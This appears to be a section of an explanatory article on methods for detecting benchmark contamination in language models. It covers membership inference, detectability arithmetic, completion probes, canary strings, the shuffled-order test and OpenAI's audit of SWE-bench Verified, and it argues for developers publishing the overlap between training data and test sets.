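Shi and colleagues tested 18 methods on OLMo 2 in October 2026. They matched the seen and unseen texts in vocabulary and, where possible, in date and quality, so a classifier that used only the words could no longer tell the two groups apart. The best methods, including the simple adjustment for compressed size, had an average AUC of 0.68. When the groups were not matched, the AUC of individual methods rose or fell by as much as 0.42.

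Problems from GSM8K were an important exception to this average. On these, the better methods had an average AUC of 0.88 for OLMo 2, and the five best had AUCs of 0.95 to 1.00 for the newer Olmo 3. OLMo 2 was trained on each problem about six times, but repetition doesn't fully explain the result, because web pages it was trained on about nine times had an AUC of only 0.62. Other sets of specially written mathematics problems were also relatively easy to detect, but web pages about mathematics were not.

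Membership inference can therefore work much better on a benchmark than on ordinary web text. It still requires similar items that the model has certainly not seen. Shi and colleagues could use GSM8K's held-out problems because they had the training data and could check that the problems weren't in it. If a whole benchmark may have leaked, an outside evaluator has no such items. The methods can also miss altered copies. Duan and colleagues found that changing a tiny fraction of the tokens in a training text often made it look unseen.

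### How much of a benchmark has to leak

Even if a method can barely identify individual items, it may be able to detect exposure across a whole benchmark by averaging their membership scores. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) calculate how large a leak has to be for this to work. With a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, the smallest detectable share of exposed items is about

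α = 2.49 / (e√m),

where m is the number of items and e is the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen items, measured in standard deviations of the unseen items' scores. If both sets of scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUC of 0.68 corresponds to an e of about 0.66. The table gives the smallest detectable share for several cases, supposing that the evaluator knows the average score of clean items exactly.

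| Items in the benchmark | AUC 0.55 | AUC 0.68 | AUC 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | not detectable | 38% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 44% | 12% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 14% | 4% | 1% |

If an evaluator checks a benchmark of 1,000 items using a method with an AUC of 0.68 and finds no sign of exposure, a tenth of the items could still have leaked. Without an estimate of the method's power, we can't tell whether a negative result means the benchmark is clean or the test is weak.

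The formula also somewhat underestimates how many items are needed. In all nine settings that passed Shihab and colleagues' validity checks, the number it recommended gave less than an 80% chance of detection, and the number actually required was about 1.2 to 1.9 times as high. These settings needed few items, and the normal approximation behind the formula is least reliable when the number of items is small.

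The type of exposure also matters. Shihab and colleagues trained a small Pythia model on four copies of reading-comprehension questions in different forms, and compared it with a model that had the same further training without them. Exact copies increased the gap between seen and unseen items by 1.01 standardised units, paraphrases by 0.70, and copies with shuffled words by 0.44. Training on the answers or explanations alone produced an increase indistinguishable from zero, so an evaluator using this method would miss a leaked answer key.

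*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three methods for judging whether a model was trained on a given dataset. Across 25 models, the methods were right in only 201 of 335 cases (60%). One experiment used samples of 2,000 documents from eight sets of text, four that Pythia was trained on and four that it was not. Testing these samples on four sizes of Pythia gave 32 cases per method.

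| Method | How it works | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | Compares membership scores with those of a similar set known to be unseen | 28 of 32 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | Generates artificial text to use as the unseen set | 12 of 32 |
| CoDeC | Checks whether examples from the same dataset help the model predict an item | 16 of 32 |

CoDeC flagged every set, whether or not the model had trained on it, so it missed no training sets but could not tell them from similar unseen ones. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025), which describes CoDeC, contrasts it with methods that miss many cases. LLM Dataset Inference did well in this experiment because the unseen set came from the same source as the training set. In other experiments, it raised false alarms when the two sets differed in ways unrelated to training. Zarzecki and colleagues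 conclude that records of what went into training are still the most reliable basis for claims about contamination.

### Completion probes and canary strings

An evaluator who can see only a model's answers can give the model the beginning of a test item and check whether it reproduces the rest, as Wu and colleagues did with competition problems. Some versions name the benchmark in the prompt to make reproduction more likely. A long, exact continuation is strong evidence that the model was trained on the item if the text is hard to guess. A model that was not trained on the item and had a 0.5 probability of getting each token right would produce 30 correct tokens in a row about once in a billion attempts.

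A failure to complete the item is much less informative. A model can have learned the answer without being able to recite the question, and a developer may have trained it not to reproduce training text. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the two prompt-based methods had an average AUC of 0.49, no better than guessing. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how easily they could extract a text from a model and how easily membership inference could identify it. So if one of these methods finds nothing, an evaluator can't assume that the model has not seen the item.

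Benchmark authors can prepare for such checks by putting a canary string, a unique sequence of random characters, in every file. The practice began with the benchmark BIG-bench. Developers can delete any document that contains the string before training. If a model can still produce the string, it was probably trained on one of the files, because it is very unlikely to guess the characters.

This works only if every copy keeps the string. People often repost questions without it, and the sources the questions came from never had it. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues add that a web page may mention the string without containing any test items, so a model may have learned the string without seeing the test.

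### The ordering test

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that doesn't need a set of unseen items for comparison. Benchmark files list their items in a fixed order. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should not systematically assign it a higher probability than other orders, but a model trained on the file may do so because it has learned which item follows which.

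The evaluator calculates the probability that the model gives to the whole file in its published order, and then to many random shuffles of the same items. The p-value is

p = (number of shuffles more probable than the published order + 1) / (number of shuffles + 1).

If the published order beats all 99 random shuffles, p = (0 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.01. Without exposure, the published order is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would come first 1% of the time. If three shuffles beat it, p is 0.04.

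Getting a p-value of one in a million this way would take 999,999 shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also split the file into sections, compare each section's published order with the average of its shuffles, and use a t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero. This can give very small p-values with about 50 shuffles per section.

To see how well the test works, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens that included ten test sets of roughly 500 to 1,500 items. The sectioned test detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times, with p-values below one in ten billion, but none of the three that appeared once. In further experiments, detection became reliable at about four copies.

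The test requires token probabilities, which not every provider offers. It also assumes that the training data included the items together in the published order. It can miss a leak if the model was trained on reworded items, or if somebody separated and shuffled the items before training.

The test can give a false alarm when the published order isn't arbitrary. If a file groups several questions about the same paragraph, even a model that wasn't trained on the file should assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one. To look for such problems, Oren and colleagues ran the test on a model trained only on biomedical papers, which could not have included the benchmarks. They recommend that benchmark authors shuffle their items before publication and say that they did.

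They then tested five public models on up to eight benchmarks. Apart from borderline results for MMLU, which they had to calculate less rigorously, the only low p-value was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on ARC-Easy. With 38 results in the table, there is about a 4% chance of at least one p-value that low even if no model is contaminated, so this is only weak evidence of a leak. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to models with about 7 billion parameters and reports signs of contamination by multilingual benchmarks in all of them except the base version of Gemma.

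The clean results for the public models make it unlikely that their training data contains many verbatim copies, but in translation experiments by Kocyigit and colleagues, even a single copy raised scores.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks based on real problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the problem report and the code as it was before the repair, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. The original repair, known as the gold patch, is public. OpenAI released this version of the benchmark in August 2024, and developers widely used it to compare coding models. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, and stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

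For each task, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models. GPT-5 knew the task, the gold patch and the tests, and had 15 turns to try different prompts. One judge model rated how much task-specific information each answer contained, and another checked the strongest cases in case GPT-5 had given too much away. OpenAI's staff reviewed the examples that the audit includes, one for each model:

- **GPT-5.2** received a task number and part of the problem description, about a login function that should not query the database when the username is missing. It named the right function and wrote the new condition, which also covers a missing password.
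- **Claude Opus 4.5** received a task number and a short description of a problem in the astronomy package Astropy. It gave the file and function, and quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word.
- **Gemini 3 Flash** received only a task number. It reproduced details of the problem description and the repair, including the new pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers.

The examples differ in how strongly they suggest exposure. OpenAI describes GPT-5.2's answer as the exact gold patch, but the model put the new condition at the start of the function, while the gold patch puts it after a step that can fill in a missing username. A good programmer could also have guessed much of the repair from the description, though probably not the check for a password. Claude quoted lines that the repair deleted, so it could have learned them from Astropy's older public code without seeing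 the repair or the benchmark. Gemini's answer is the clearest evidence of exposure, because a task number alone doesn't reveal the problem.

**Faulty tests.** The audit also found faulty tasks in the benchmark. Engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and judged that 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the description did not mention, such as a particular function name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

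The 59.4% applies only to these difficult tasks and comes to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every task except these 82 would score 83.6%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, and faulty tests could explain much of that slowdown even if no model had seen any of the tasks.

The two problems can interact, because a model that has memorized the original repair also has the information needed to pass an unfair test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the engineers had considered almost impossible. The tests for one required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included a statement that the web framework Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

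Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, but that figure isn't an estimate of how much exposure inflated the score. The model may have guessed some of the missing details. Where a test would reject a correct repair, remembering the expected version may have given a capable model the pass it deserved. Exposure may also have helped with ordinary tasks, which the figure leaves out.

The audit doesn't give the number of the 500 tasks each model had seen, or compare scores on seen and unseen tasks, so it provides neither factor in the formula for inflation. OpenAI's conclusion that improvements on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure is plausible, but the published evidence shows only that all three models had seen some of the material, not how much this raised their scores.

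OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where its probes found fewer and milder signs of exposure and no model reproduced a complete gold patch. This makes heavy memorisation less likely, but failed probes are only weak evidence that the tasks are new to the models.

### Publishing the overlap

Developers can search their own training data, which outsiders usually can't. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues therefore argue that any developer who reports a score on a public test should either release the training data or publish how much it overlaps with the test. They compare this to the expectation that statisticians report confidence intervals with their results.

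One of their examples is GPT-4. When OpenAI released the model in 2023, it reported results on Codeforces programming problems and said it had found no contamination. Outside users then reported that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones they tried. The newer problems may have been harder, but a published figure for the overlap between the test problems and the training data would have helped readers judge the original score.

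The researchers checked the main models of 30 developers as of September 2024. Only nine met their standard. Four of these had open training data, four came with a published overlap analysis, and Apple's came with a description of how the company had filtered out test items. The other 21 included models from Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral.

Overlap figures can mislead. Developers use different run lengths and thresholds, so 5% for one model may mean something quite different from 5% for another. A low figure from an n-gram search can also be falsely reassuring. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues accept these limits but point out that probing a model from outside is even less reliable. They tried to organise a shared method, and Meta, Cohere and Writer were interested, but few developers had enough incentive to adopt it.

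More recent evidence on reporting is patchy. The developers of Soofi S and Cursor each disclosed a specific leak in 2026, but not as part of routine overlap reporting. In its audit, OpenAI published examples from questioning GPT-5.2 but did not report how many of the tasks were in that model's training data. According to Shi and colleagues, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 were the only open models whose pretraining, mid-training and post-training data were all fully accessible.

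To correct a score, readers would need to know the percentage of overlapping items, the search method, the training stage in which the items appeared and how often they appeared. If they also had separate scores on the overlapping and clean items, for both the model and a reference model that was not trained on the overlapping items, they could roughly estimate how much the overlap inflated the score.
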